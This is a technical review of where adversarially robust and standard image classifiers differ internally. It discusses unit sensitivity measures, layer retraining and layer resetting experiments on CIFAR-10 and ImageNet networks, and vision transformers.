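A unit's label describes the pictures that activate it, but not how easily an attack can disturb it. An attack can change a network's predicted class only by changing activations on the way to the class scores, so comparing every unit's activation on a clean picture and on its attacked version shows which units the attack changed. If robust and standard networks decide along different internal paths, attacks might disturb them in different places. Across such measurements, units consistently change much less in robust networks than in standard ones. Results are far less consistent about where the difference lies, partly because small details of the measurement change the answer.

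### How to measure the change

For a channel F, the average change that Zhang and colleagues measure over N pictures is:

$$\sigma(F) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\|F(x_i)-F(x_i')\|_1}{\dim F(x_i)}$$

Here F(x_i) is the channel's grid of activations on the clean picture, F(x_i') is the grid on the attacked picture, the double bars add up absolute values, and dim is the number of positions in the grid. The sensitivity ratio divides the same change by the size of the clean activations:

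$$\sigma_{\text{ratio}}(F) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\|F(x_i)-F(x_i')\|_1}{\|F(x_i)\|_1}$$

Suppose a channel has four positions with activations 2, 0, 4 and 2, and an attack changes them to 3, 0, 4 and 3. The total change is 2, so the sensitivity is 2/4 = 0.5 and the ratio is 2/8 = 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues call the 10% of units with the highest σ in each layer the sensitive ones, which is about 51 units in a layer with 512 channels. To compare how much an attack affects different layers, they average the sensitivity ratio over each layer's sensitive units. Counting the sensitive units wouldn't work, because they make up 10% of every layer by definition.

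The selection ranks units by the raw change in activation, which favours units with large activations. A unit that goes from 10 to 12 ranks above one that goes from 1 to 2, even though the second unit's activation doubles.

### The last four convolutional layers of VGG-16

Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of VGG-16, a plain stack of 13 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10. The standard copy classified 91.1% of clean test pictures correctly. The robust copy, trained on an equal mix of clean pictures and pictures attacked with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, reached 85.1%. Under PGD with the same budget, the standard copy fell to 0.1% and the robust one to 37.2%.

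In both copies, the sensitivity ratio grew from layer to layer as the perturbation travelled through the network, but it grew faster in the standard one. They list exact values for layers 10 to 13, measured both directly after the convolution ("conv") and after the next step, which turns negative activations into zero ("ReLU"):

| Point of measurement | Standard, budget 1/255 | Standard, budget 8/255 | Robust, budget 1/255 | Robust, budget 8/255 |
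|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv10 | 0.47 | 1.18 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| conv11 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| conv12 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| conv13 | 1.08 | 1.88 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| ReLU10 | 2.14 | 9.96 | 0.57 | 2.52 |
| ReLU11 | 4.26 | 9.12 | 0.68 | 3.22 |
| ReLU12 | 5.43 | 20.59 | 0.48 | 4.05 |
| ReLU13 | 7.36 | 15.83 | 0.82 | 8.24 |

The robust network has the lower ratio in every row, at every budget. Zhang and colleagues also found lower sensitivity in robust copies of two other networks, Inception-V3 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes, so the difference in size doesn't seem to depend on the architecture.

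The conv rows also suggest a difference in location. At all eight budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, the standard network's ratio peaks at conv13 and the robust network's at conv12. This does not establish that adversarial training makes the last convolutional layer in particular damp a disturbance that the standard network amplifies.

After the ReLU step, however, the order reverses at 8/255, with the standard network peaking at layer 12 and the robust one at layer 13. At 1/255 both peak at layer 13. The networks and attacks are the same in both sets of measurements, which differ only in whether they are taken before or after the ReLU.

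### Why the ReLU step moves the peak

A ReLU can't increase the change in any activation, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the much higher values in the ReLU rows that the ReLU steps amplify the error, while the convolutions reduce it.

The ratio of the total change to the total size of the clean activations can still grow, because the ReLU also shrinks the clean activations. For example, a channel might have clean activations −1, −1, −1 and 0.1, and an attack might raise each by 0.5. Before the ReLU, the total change is 2 and the clean size is 3.1, so the ratio is about 0.65. After the ReLU, the clean activations are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, and the attacked ones are 0, 0, 0 and 0.6. The change falls to 0.5, but the ratio rises to 5.

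If a channel's total activation is the same on the clean and attacked pictures, its ratio can't exceed 2, since the attack can at most remove all the old activation and put the same amount somewhere else. A ratio of 20 is possible only if the channel is at least 19 times as active on the attacked picture. The ReLU rows therefore mostly reflect channels that were nearly inactive on the clean picture and became active under attack, and a few of these can dominate an average. The standard network's value at ReLU12 looks too erratic to locate a peak with. It rises from 5.43 at a budget of 1/255 to 20.60 at 2/255, then moves up and down between 17.29 and 20.59 as the budget grows to 8/255.

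It is unclear which set of rows is better. Measuring after the ReLU captures the activations the next layer receives, but the ratio is more stable before the ReLU.

When the budget grows eightfold, the robust network's ratio at conv10 grows sevenfold, from 0.06 to 0.42, while the standard network's grows only two and a half times. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the standard network's middle layers remove some of the noise. It seems at least as likely that the standard network's ratios grow less because they are approaching the limit of 2. At a budget of 8/255, its attacked activations at conv13 may have little in common with the clean ones.

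### The same disturbance at different budgets

An attack of 8/255 causes the standard network to fail almost completely and the robust one only partly. This alone explains some of the difference in the late layers, because the class scores depend on the late activations, so a label can't change unless those activations do. Comparing the two networks at similar levels of disruption would be more informative.

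The table allows a rough version of this comparison. The standard network at 1/255 and the robust one at 8/255 have similar ratios at conv10 (0.47 and 0.42), conv11 (0.65 and 0.62) and conv12 (0.83 and 0.89). At conv13 the ratios differ more, at 1.08 for the standard network and 0.66 for the robust one. As before, the last convolution stands out this way only before the ReLU. After it, the robust network has the higher value at layer 13 (8.24 against 7.36). A claim that robust training changes layer 13 most therefore needs to specify whether the change is measured before or after the ReLU.

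The location also depends on the kind of disturbance. With Gaussian noise instead of an attack, the standard network's ratio peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly, and then rose again. Zhang and colleagues think this means that the early layers, which detect small local patterns, are sensitive to random high-frequency noise.

### Do attacks with different targets move the same units?

An attacker can aim for a particular wrong label. Zhang and colleagues made attacks aimed at ten different labels and found the sensitive units for each, layer by layer, in a standard VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and a standard ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They measured the overlap between the ten sets of units, for instance by dividing the number of units shared by all ten sets by the number in at least one. The sets overlapped a lot in the early layers and little in the late ones.

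They attribute this to early layers responding to edges and textures that many classes share, so every attack exploits the same weaknesses there, while late units are more specific to certain classes. The late result is almost inevitable, since an attack targeting "frog" has to raise the units that feed the "frog" score. The early result may partly come from the 10% rule. If a few early channels have much larger activations than the rest, they will probably show the largest undivided change under any attack.

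This test covered only standard networks, so the results don't show whether robust networks have less overlap in their early layers. If they do, it would be a sign that adversarial training had removed a common weakness.

### What the disturbed units do for the network

In the penultimate layer, each unit's contribution to the wrong class's score is its activation multiplied by its weight. Zhang and colleagues ranked the units by this contribution and by sensitivity. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.43 over the ten CIFAR-10 classes and ranged from 0.36 to 0.53. So the units that an attack changes most also tend to add more to the wrong class's score, though there are many exceptions.

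The network also depends on these units, since scaling them down destroyed its clean accuracy. Mild scaling made the network slightly more robust, but with further scaling it did worse under attack than a control network in which the same number of randomly chosen other units had been scaled down. Attacks therefore don't seem to work through spare units that could simply be removed.

Activation size complicates both results. Units with large activations tend to have a large σ, contribute more to the scores and have a larger effect when scaled down. Randomly chosen units usually have smaller activations, so the control removed less activation. A control group of units with similar activations would show whether sensitivity matters beyond activation size.

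Zhang and colleagues then tried to make a network robust by holding the sensitive units still. They started from the standard VGG-16, froze its first seven convolutional layers and fine-tuned the other six on attacked pictures, with an added penalty on the change in each layer's sensitive units. The result was slightly better than ordinary adversarial training of the whole network:

| Network (VGG-16, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Under PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
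|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no penalty | 85.1% | 37.4% |
| Penalty on the sensitive units | 86.0% | 39.6% |
| Penalty on all units | 85.2% | 37.9% |
| Penalty on a random 10% of units | 83.5% | 35.5% |

The choice of units made a difference of only a few percentage points. Units in the frozen layers stayed as sensitive as before, yet the network became about as robust as one in which every layer could change. At least for this network and attack, the late layers could learn to cope with the disturbance that standard early layers let through. This is hard to reconcile with the retraining experiments of Siddiqui and Breuel, which point to the early layers.

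### How far a unit has to move

Suri and Evans instead measured sensitivity by the smallest change in a unit's output that flips the decision. They calculated this change for the 512 units in the penultimate layer of VGG-19 networks for CIFAR-10. Their method doesn't cover earlier layers.

Suri and Evans found that, in both the standard and the adversarially trained network, most units had to move a moderate distance to flip the decision, and some had to move little enough for an attacker to exploit. This is consistent with the finding of Zhang and colleagues that robust units move less under attack. If a unit has to move by 2 to flip the decision in either network, and an attack moves it by 3 in the standard network and by 0.3 in the robust one, the robust network is safer. Suri and Evans also rescaled the distances before comparing them, so the two distributions could have similar shapes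 even if one network needed movements several times as large as the other.

They had hoped to make networks more robust by pruning the most sensitive units, meaning those with the smallest flipping change. Pruning 20% of them lowered clean accuracy by 9 percentage points and robust accuracy by 3, and no amount of pruning improved robustness while keeping accuracy usable. They saw the same trend in standard and adversarially trained networks. Pruning nearly half of the units, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference.

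Suri and Evans think this contradicts the view that networks have separate useful and robust features. But a small change in a unit can flip the decision when that unit has a large weight in the difference between two class scores. Pruning such units removes the ones the decision depends on most, which should do damage whether or not their features are robust. The result does show that the networks' fragility isn't confined to a few units that the classification can do without.

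A unit's flipping change is also somewhat related to how often real attacks succeed. When Suri and Evans searched for pictures that would move one chosen penultimate unit by the required amount, they usually had more success with units that needed to move less. This pattern held for roughly the first 400 units in the ranking but broke down for the rest, which hardly vary from picture to picture.

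Suri and Evans also trained a third network without any attacked pictures, using a penalty that makes its units harder to flip. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 fooled it on 49.5% of the pictures, about as often as it fooled the adversarially trained network (50.7%), and its clean accuracy was higher (92.9% against 78.3%). Suri and Evans count this as higher robustness than adversarial training gave, but their own single-unit attacks suggest otherwise. When they tried the 16 most sensitive units one after another, they fooled the third network on 66.9% of the pictures and the adversarially trained one on only 47.9%. A restricted attack shouldn't beat the full one, so PGD was probably missing existing adversarial examples. The penalty helped, but less than the PGD comparison suggests.

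### A separate attack on every unit

Zhang and colleagues measured how much units change under an attack designed to change the label. In that test, a unit may stay the same only because changing it wouldn't help the attack. Guo, Lee and colleagues avoid this problem in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as biological neural representations* (2022) by attacking each unit in the penultimate layer separately. For each unit and picture, they use 100 random starts to search for the perturbation that changes the unit's activation most. They then divide that change by the standard deviation of the unit's activation over many clean pictures.

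It is better to compare a unit's change under attack with its standard deviation over clean pictures than with the size of its activation. Suppose a unit stays between 99 and 101 on all clean pictures and goes to 105 under attack. Its sensitivity ratio is only about 5%, but it has moved well outside its clean range. The standard deviation also stays the same when a constant is added to the unit's output, and it doesn't drop to nearly zero just because the unit is inactive on one picture.

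In a standard ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the attacks moved the units by more than ten times their normal variation on average. The units moved far less in two robust networks, a ResNet-50 and a wider version with an ℓ2 training budget of 3. This is good evidence that late units in robust networks are steadier in general, not just in the directions that change the label.

Guo and colleagues also recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, an area near the end of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. They attacked these sites with pictures designed using a model of the recordings. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than the standard network's units, but slightly more sensitive than the robust networks' units. Since the attacks relied on an imperfect model, the sites' true sensitivity can only be higher.

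Monkeys and people seem to recognise objects reliably despite this sensitivity. Perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 1 already changed the sites' responses, yet people asked to spot such perturbations were right 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. Guo and colleagues point out that either primate vision is less robust than it seems, or something later in the brain corrects the errors. If something later does correct them, sensitive units would be compatible with a robust decision. The same could be true of an artificial network, so a layer with sensitive units isn't necessarily the layer where its decisions go wrong.

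### Differences in the second layer

Is the difference already there near the input? Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, looked at the second convolutional layer of a small network, which has 128 channels. Each of them sees a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. Their measure uses mutual information, written I(X; g(X)), which expresses how much a unit's output g(X) tells one about the picture X. The vulnerability of a unit is the largest loss of information that an attacker can cause:

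$$RV_\epsilon(g) = \sup_{X'}\left[I(X;g(X)) - I(X';g(X'))\right]$$

Here X' is the set of pictures after the attacker has changed each one within the budget ε. Multiplying a unit's output by a constant doesn't change the information in it, so this measure doesn't depend on the unit's scale, unlike the undivided change σ.

Averaged over two networks of each kind, the 128 units of the robust networks were clearly less vulnerable than those of the standard ones. Zhu and colleagues write that the difference is larger in higher layers, but they don't plot it. They also note that the second-layer units of the standard network could still support a robust classifier despite their vulnerability. This agrees with the results Zhang and colleagues got when they froze the early layers.

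The measure is only approximate, because mutual information can't be computed exactly for such pictures. Zhu and colleagues estimate it with another neural network and search for the worst perturbations by gradient descent. The information a unit loses may also have nothing to do with the class. Still, Zhang and colleagues used a much simpler measure and also found that the robust network's units were less sensitive in the first convolutional layer of VGG-16. The effect of adversarial training on the units therefore seems to begin in the first layers, even if it becomes larger in later ones.

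### Attacks that start inside the network

All these measurements begin with a change to the picture. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, changed the activations of a hidden layer directly and checked whether the remaining layers still gave the right label. Let h_i(x) be the activations of layer i. They set the budget for each layer in proportion to the largest change that an ordinary attack on the picture causes in that layer, averaged over the test pictures:

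$$\epsilon_i \propto \text{mean}_x\,\|h_i(x) - h_i(x^{\text{adv}})\|_\infty$$

Kumari and colleagues found that, with such budgets, the hidden layers of robust networks were more vulnerable than the input. Accuracy under attack fell with the depth of the layer, then recovered in the last few layers. This held on all the datasets they tried, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the steady units that other papers found in robust networks, because an attack on a hidden layer has much more freedom than one on the picture. Suppose an attack on the picture changes one activation in a layer by 0.5 and the others by about 0.05. If the factor of proportion is 1, the budget lets the hidden attack change all of them by 0.5, which is about ten times as much in total. Many of the resulting activation patterns may be ones that no picture could produce. The robust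 network wasn't trained on these patterns because its early layers don't pass them on.

A second measurement supports the same conclusion. Kumari and colleagues estimated how strongly the output reacts to small changes at different depths by dividing the change in the output by the change that caused it. The robust network reacted less than the standard one to changes in the picture, but there was no consistent difference for changes to hidden layers. If the later parts of the two networks react about equally strongly, the robust network's advantage probably comes from earlier layers that let less of the disturbance through. The estimate used random noise, though, so the reaction to the worst possible change could differ.

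To reduce the weakness of the hidden layers, Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned robust networks for a few more epochs while attacking both the image and one hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, two epochs raised accuracy under PGD from 47.1% to 53.8%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. Random noise in the hidden layer had no such effect, and neither did two more epochs of ordinary adversarial training. The gain was larger when they attacked deeper layers, up to a point near the end of the network. So making the late layers steadier can still improve a network whose early layers block much of an attack.

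### Silent units and always-active channels

How much an attack changes a unit also depends on whether the unit is active. If a unit's value before the ReLU is well below zero, a small perturbation leaves its output at zero, while a unit that is always positive passes every change on. Suri and Evans found that adversarial training produces more zero activations in the penultimate layer of VGG-19. Carletti and colleagues report nearly the opposite, that channels are more densely active in robust networks than in standard ones.

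In one study, robust networks had more channels that were densely active on every picture in the dataset than standard networks did. A channel counted as densely active on a picture if at least 95% of its positions exceeded a small threshold. This difference appeared in all the architectures tested, including ResNets of several sizes and VGG-16, and the number of such channels usually increased with the training budget. The ReLU leaves almost all values in these channels unchanged, so the network computes a simpler function than its number of layers would allow.

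The two findings can both be true. For example, suppose a standard and a robust network each have a layer with ten channels. In the standard network, each channel is active half of the time. In the robust one, three are always active and the other seven are active 20% of the time. The robust layer then has more channels that are always active (three instead of none) but also more zeros (56% of all activations instead of 50%). Carletti and colleagues describe two such groups of channels in robust networks, those that are always or almost always active and the rest. They suggest that the first group might control what the second passes on, but they haven't tested this.

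Differences in method could also explain the results. Suri and Evans looked at one late layer, while Carletti and colleagues looked at the outputs of blocks throughout the network. Suri and Evans also rescaled the activations using their lowest and highest values. If a unit usually lies between 1 and 3 but reaches 100 on a single picture, nearly all its rescaled values will be close to zero, even though the unit is always active. Applying both measures to the same layer of the same networks would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have done this.

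Carletti and colleagues also counted redundant channels, meaning active channels whose activation grids nearly match another channel's (a cosine similarity above 0.95). Robust networks had more of them, and again the number rose with the training budget. This affects the measures of sensitivity. Suppose ten identical channels replace a single one and each takes a tenth of its weight. The smallest change to any one of them that flips the decision is then ten times as large, so each unit looks much less sensitive by Suri and Evans's measure. But a perturbation moves all ten together, so the decision is as fragile as before. Suri and Evans also guess that redundancy is why they could prune half of the units without much effect.

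### Transformers

All the networks discussed so far are convolutional. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. Each layer first exchanges information between the patches (attention) and then processes each patch separately (the MLP block).

*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) ranks the units in each layer of a vision transformer by activation times gradient, a rough estimate of their effect on the output, once for clean pictures and once for attacked ones. Units that reach the top of the ranking only on attacked pictures count as adversarial. Layers 0 to 2 had few adversarial units. With the cutoff set at the top 1% or 2%, their share rose to between 30% and 40% in layers 3 to 8, then dropped sharply in the last one or two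 layers. The MLP blocks were the most affected part.

The disturbance grows with depth, as in VGG-16, but then drops at the end, which the conv rows for the standard VGG-16 do not show. However, the two methods measure different quantities. An attack could double the activation of every important unit without changing the ranking, in which case this method would find no adversarial units but the sensitivity ratio would be 1.

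Large transformers also have a few activations that are far larger than all the others. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) plots the largest activation in each layer of three models for a clean picture and its attacked version. The attack mostly lowered this activation in OpenCLIP and DINOv2 but raised it in DeiT-III, where the difference was visible mainly in the very last layers. With one picture per model, this only suggests that the location of the change varies between transformers, too. The paper's defence adds learned inputs to the network, which isn't the same as adversarial training.

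*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) compares networks before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned transformers tended to reach the correct class in an earlier layer than the original did, and with more certainty. Despite the title, the training images contained common corruptions such as blur, not adversarial examples, and the improvement didn't carry over to other families of corruption. A layer-by-layer comparison like the one for VGG-16 still seems to be missing for transformers trained on adversarial examples.

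## Retraining and resetting parts of a network

Retraining part of a network tests more directly which layers would have to change to stop an attack, whereas measuring activations shows only where the attack's disturbance is large. If adversarial training of the early layers alone makes a standard network robust, changing those layers is enough. If ordinary retraining of the early layers makes a robust network fragile, its late layers can't keep it robust by themselves.

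### Four ways to retrain one side of a network

Siddiqui and Breuel divided VGG and ResNet networks into six modules, with boundaries where the network lowers the resolution of its activation grids. They trained a whole network and chose a cut-off between two modules. They then gave the layers on one side fresh random weights and retrained them while the other side stayed frozen. Standard networks got adversarial retraining and robust networks got ordinary retraining. With VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

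- A standard network with adversarially retrained early layers became much more robust.
- A standard network with adversarially retrained late layers did not become robust.
- A robust network with ordinarily retrained early layers lost its robustness. Retraining the first two modules was enough, and it hardly changed the clean accuracy.
- A robust network with ordinarily retrained late layers stayed robust, provided the frozen part included the early layers.

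Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that adversarial training of the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness. When they moved the cut-off for adversarial training one layer at a time in ResNet-18, the first layer brought the largest gain, and the gains flattened after about seven layers. They also retrained every combination of modules to check whether some mixture of early and late ones worked better, but the median robust accuracy still fell whenever the first modules lacked adversarial training.

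The later modules mattered more on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that larger objects require units that take input from more of the picture. Since CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, the number of classes can't explain the shift.

On the full ImageNet, where they tested only ResNet-50, the middle modules were important too. Adversarial retraining that left out the first two modules still gave poor robustness, but retraining only those two was no longer enough. They think this is partly because most of the network's weights are in later modules.

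The ImageNet experiment also used different training. For the smaller datasets, Siddiqui and Breuel trained against seven steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, on an equal mix of clean and attacked pictures. For ImageNet, they used a single step from a random starting point with a budget of 4/255, and retrained without clean pictures. One-step training can overfit to the attack it uses, as Mądry and colleagues found. If that happened at some cut-offs and not at others, the differences between them would reflect the training method more than the layers.

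They tested all the networks with 200 steps of PGD from one starting point. They did not use a stronger set of attacks, such as AutoAttack, because they wanted to compare layers rather than measure absolute robustness. This is reasonable if PGD works about equally well on all the partly retrained networks, but they did not check whether it does.

### A second set of retraining experiments

In *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) ran the same four conditions on CIFAR-10 and published the accuracy at every cut-off. They also added controls in which they retrained the network with the same kind of training it had first received. Their ResNet has 17 convolutions on its main path. After ordinary training, it classified 94.5% of clean images correctly and none under attack. After adversarial training, it classified 84.0% correctly when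 clean and 48.4% under attack. They used ten PGD steps for adversarial training and a hundred for testing, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

The table gives robust accuracy for three of their cut-offs, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Early layers | Late layers | Cut after 5 convolutions | Cut after 9 | Cut after 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, frozen | Adversarially retrained | 43.1% (83.0%) | 17.5% (72.5%) | Did not learn |
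| Robust, frozen | Ordinarily retrained | 1.4% (92.0%) | 12.5% (89.5%) | 29.3% (86.2%) |
| Adversarially retrained | Standard, frozen | 13.6% (17.0%) | 29.8% (52.0%) | 45.8% (78.6%) |
| Ordinarily retrained | Robust, frozen | 0.2% (89.4%) | 0.0% (91.7%) | 0.1% (93.8%) |

The controls kept 45% to 48% robust accuracy at these cut-offs when both rounds of training were adversarial, so splitting the network does little harm by itself.

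In the bottom row, as in Siddiqui and Breuel, robust late layers give no protection when the early layers come from ordinary training. Retraining the first convolution alone lowered robust accuracy to 13.4%.

The top row does not fit their conclusion. When the first five convolutions were standard and frozen, adversarial training of the rest reached 43.1%, only about five points below the fully robust network. When the first five were robust and frozen, ordinary training of the rest reached 1.4%. In this ResNet, most of the robustness did not require adversarial training of the first five convolutions, and adversarial training of those layers alone provided little of it.

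This comparison favours the late side, which has twelve of the 17 convolutions. With a more even split after nine convolutions, the two arrangements are much closer, at 17.5% and 12.5%. With a split after thirteen, only the network with the robust early side learns at all. Which side looks more important therefore depends on where the network is split, so a claim about "early layers" needs to include the number of layers.

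Adversarially retraining the early layers also worked less well than in Siddiqui and Breuel's experiments. With five convolutions retrained, the network was barely better than guessing, even on clean images. With seven, it reached 26.7% accuracy under attack, and it needed twelve to come within three points of full adversarial training.

Several differences could explain this. Siddiqui and Breuel retrained for 300 epochs, compared with 80 for this ResNet, and the clean pictures in their batches may have helped the new early layers work with the frozen late ones. They also used the same ResNet layout for every dataset. In its usual form, that layout shrinks a picture to a quarter of its height and width before the first residual block, so the first layer may have an unusually large effect on which details of a CIFAR-10 picture survive.

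### Accuracy, loss and single layers

Bakiskan and colleagues base much of their case for the early layers on loss under attack rather than accuracy, because accuracy is the same whether a network gives the wrong label a probability of 51% or 99%. By this measure, the first layers contribute a lot to robustness. A network with five robust convolutions followed by ordinarily retrained ones had an average loss of 19.8, compared with 38.1 for the standard network and 1.6 for the robust one.

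However, a loss of 19.8 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of about three in a billion. Its outputs are less extreme than before, but its decisions are just as wrong. The reverse arrangement, with standard early layers and adversarially trained later layers, had a loss of only 1.8. At this cut-off, then, adversarially training the later layers also gives the better loss.

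Their experiments on single layers are better evidence. They took the fully robust ResNet, reset one layer and retrained only that layer on clean pictures. Robust accuracy fell from 48.4% to 14.1% when they did this to the first convolution, but only to 39.2% for the last convolution and 45.1% for the final layer, which computes the class scores. When they retrained the first convolution adversarially instead, robust accuracy was 48.1%, so the damage came from the ordinary training and not from the reset. The damage didn't decrease steadily with depth, since retraining the sixth convolution did almost as much as retraining the first.

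In the opposite experiment, adversarially retraining one layer of the standard ResNet never gave more than 9.7% robust accuracy, which is no better than guessing, whichever layer was retrained. So making one layer robust can't make a standard network robust, even though one fragile early layer can ruin a robust network. Bakiskan and colleagues ran every experiment only once, which makes gaps of two or three points unreliable but matters little for gaps of 30.

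### When the late layers cannot learn

In VGG-16, standard early layers hindered adversarial training more. Adversarially training the whole network gave 42.5% robust accuracy. With two standard convolutions frozen, adversarially training the rest gave 33.5%, and with three frozen it gave 22.7%. With four frozen, the network never got above random guessing. Bakiskan and colleagues think that after four standard convolutions the perturbation has grown too large for the later layers to learn from their input.

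Yet in the work on neuron sensitivity, Zhang, Liu and colleagues froze the first seven convolutions of a standard VGG-16 and still reached 39.6% accuracy under attack. They penalised changes in the sensitive units and fine-tuned late layers that could already classify clean pictures, while Bakiskan and colleagues started the late layers from random weights. The two studies' networks and attacks also differed in other details, so the comparison isn't exact. It still suggests that the standard early layers passed on enough information for a robust decision, and that late layers trained from random weights didn't learn to use it.

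Retraining experiments are generally harder to interpret when they fail. Success shows that the retrained layers can do the job, but failure might mean either that the job is impossible with those layers or only that training didn't manage it.

One can say exactly when it is impossible. Let g be the frozen early part of the network, and let x and x′ be pictures from different classes. If the budget allows changes δ and δ′ such that

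$$g(x+\delta) = g(x'+\delta')$$

then the late layers receive identical activations in the two cases, and any label they give is wrong for one of them. If no such pair exists, some function of the activations labels every attacked picture correctly, but computing it might take more layers than remain after the cut.

Siddiqui and Breuel took activation vectors from random positions in the grids of standard and robust versions of a ResNet-50 and plotted them in two dimensions, separately for clean and attacked pictures. In the standard network, the two sets already differed after the first group of layers and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In the robust network, they matched closely at every depth. They infer that an attack on a standard network creates activations that clean pictures never produce, and that later layers can't classify these activations consistently.

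The plots don't establish the last step. Late layers trained on attacked pictures can learn to handle unfamiliar activations, as long as attacked cats and attacked dogs still produce different activations. The layers would fail if the activations for different classes overlapped, but the plots only separate clean pictures from attacked ones. The plots also compress hundreds of dimensions into two, which can distort distances.

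### Early layers come first

A simpler explanation for why ordinary retraining does more damage near the input is that it picks up any pattern that predicts the label, robust or not. An early layer can draw on all the fragile patterns in the pixels, while a late layer can only use what earlier layers pass on. Ordinary retraining could therefore do more damage in early layers even if the robust features formed late in the network.

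In the earlier example of 100 patch detectors, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can lower their average only from 0.3 to 0.25. An early layer might compute the detectors and a late layer average them. If ordinary retraining then replaces the detectors with new ones that also give 0.3 but react ten times as strongly to small changes, the same attack lowers the average by 0.5, to −0.2, and the decision can flip. Retraining the early layer has removed the robustness, even though the averaging that made a robust feature out of fragile ones happens in the late layer, which hasn't changed.

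The experiments show that late layers depend on early ones to limit how much of the disturbance gets through, but they don't show that robust features lie in the early layers.

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) ran one of the four experiments before Siddiqui and Breuel did, and described the result in nearly opposite terms. They divided robust wide residual networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 17 blocks and retrained the last few on clean images. Retraining only the very last blocks slightly increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, but accuracy dropped suddenly as they retrained more. They conclude that a robust network's robustness comes mainly from robust deep features.

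"Deep features" here means the activations that the last layers receive, which all the earlier weights help produce. Siddiqui and Breuel's "early layers" refers to some of those weights. Much of the apparent disagreement about location is therefore about what to call the same result.

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that these deep activations are useful beyond the original task. They took a robust ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and retrained only its final layer, using clean CIFAR-10 pictures. The retrained network classified 88.3% of clean test pictures correctly, and 22.7% under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 5/255. A standard ResNet-50 retrained the same way reached 90.5% and 0.01%.

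The robustness carried over less well to new classes. After a robust network was trained on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and its final layer was retrained, robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 25.2% on the same half and 15.9% on the other half. Some of what makes the activations robust seems to be specific to the classes the network was trained on, though clean accuracy was also lower on the other half.

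### Whether fragile patterns survive the early layers

The experiments on altered datasets did not show whether a robust network never computes non-robust patterns or computes them early and gives them little weight later. Retraining the late layers in the ordinary way, with the early robust layers frozen, partly answers this, because the new layers are trained to use any predictive pattern in the frozen layers' output. If that output contained no non-robust patterns, the new layers should be about as robust as the old ones.

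In Bakiskan and colleagues' ResNet, robust accuracy was 1.4% with the first five robust convolutions frozen, 12.5% with nine, 29.3% with thirteen, and 45.1% when only the final layer was new. Fragile patterns therefore seem to pass through the first five convolutions in a form that later layers can use, and the robust network's later layers seem to remove or weaken them gradually. This better fits the view that robust and standard networks share some early features but process them differently in later layers.

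The figures probably overstate how much survives. New layers can also be fragile because of accidents in their own weights, like the ones Nakkiran's adversarial examples exploit, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent those. The first layers do matter, because robust accuracy falls to almost nothing when ordinary layers replace them.

### Resetting a layer without retraining it

A simpler test is to reset one layer of a trained network to its weights from before training, leave the other layers unchanged, and measure the accuracy without further training. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) did this with standard networks in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* They call a layer critical if the accuracy collapses and ambient if it hardly changes.

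In simple networks on MNIST, only the first layer was critical. VGG networks on CIFAR-10 had more critical layers, also near the input. In ResNets, the critical layers were spread over the network, often at the start of a group of blocks. The other residual blocks mattered little. Resetting one in a ResNet-152 raised the average CIFAR-10 error only from 8.54% to 8.74%.

Siddiqui and Breuel applied the test to a standard and a robust ResNet-50. The robust network depended heavily on its first layers, while the standard one did not. They take this as a sign that the first layers change a lot during adversarial training to cope with the perturbations.

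That inference is doubtful, because resetting a layer measures how much the other layers rely on what it has learned, not how far its weights have moved. In simple networks on MNIST, Zhang, Bengio and Singer found no obvious connection between the effect of a reset and the distance the weights had moved, and in some ResNets they found only a weak one. In VGG-16, individual weights in the late layers had moved a long way, yet resetting those layers did no harm. The average movement per weight, however, did follow the pattern of critical layers.

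The robust network may also have more critical layers simply because its task is harder. In Zhang, Bengio and Singer's experiments, layers became more sensitive to resetting when the network was narrower or the dataset more difficult. Adversarial training gives a network of the same size a harder task, so it should leave fewer layers unused. A standard network trained on a harder dataset would be a useful comparison.

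Another limit is that layers can compensate for one another. Resetting one ambient layer at a time did little damage, but resetting all of them together usually ruined the network, and at best about half could be reset at once. A standard ResNet-50 that still works after any one early layer is reset may therefore need most of its early layers.

Siddiqui and Breuel also found that resetting an early layer tended to make a standard network more resistant to attack, and they suggest that the network's fragility comes from training. Part of this gain could be trivial, because a network that gives every CIFAR-10 picture the same label is right 10% of the time under any attack, while a working standard network is almost never right under PGD.

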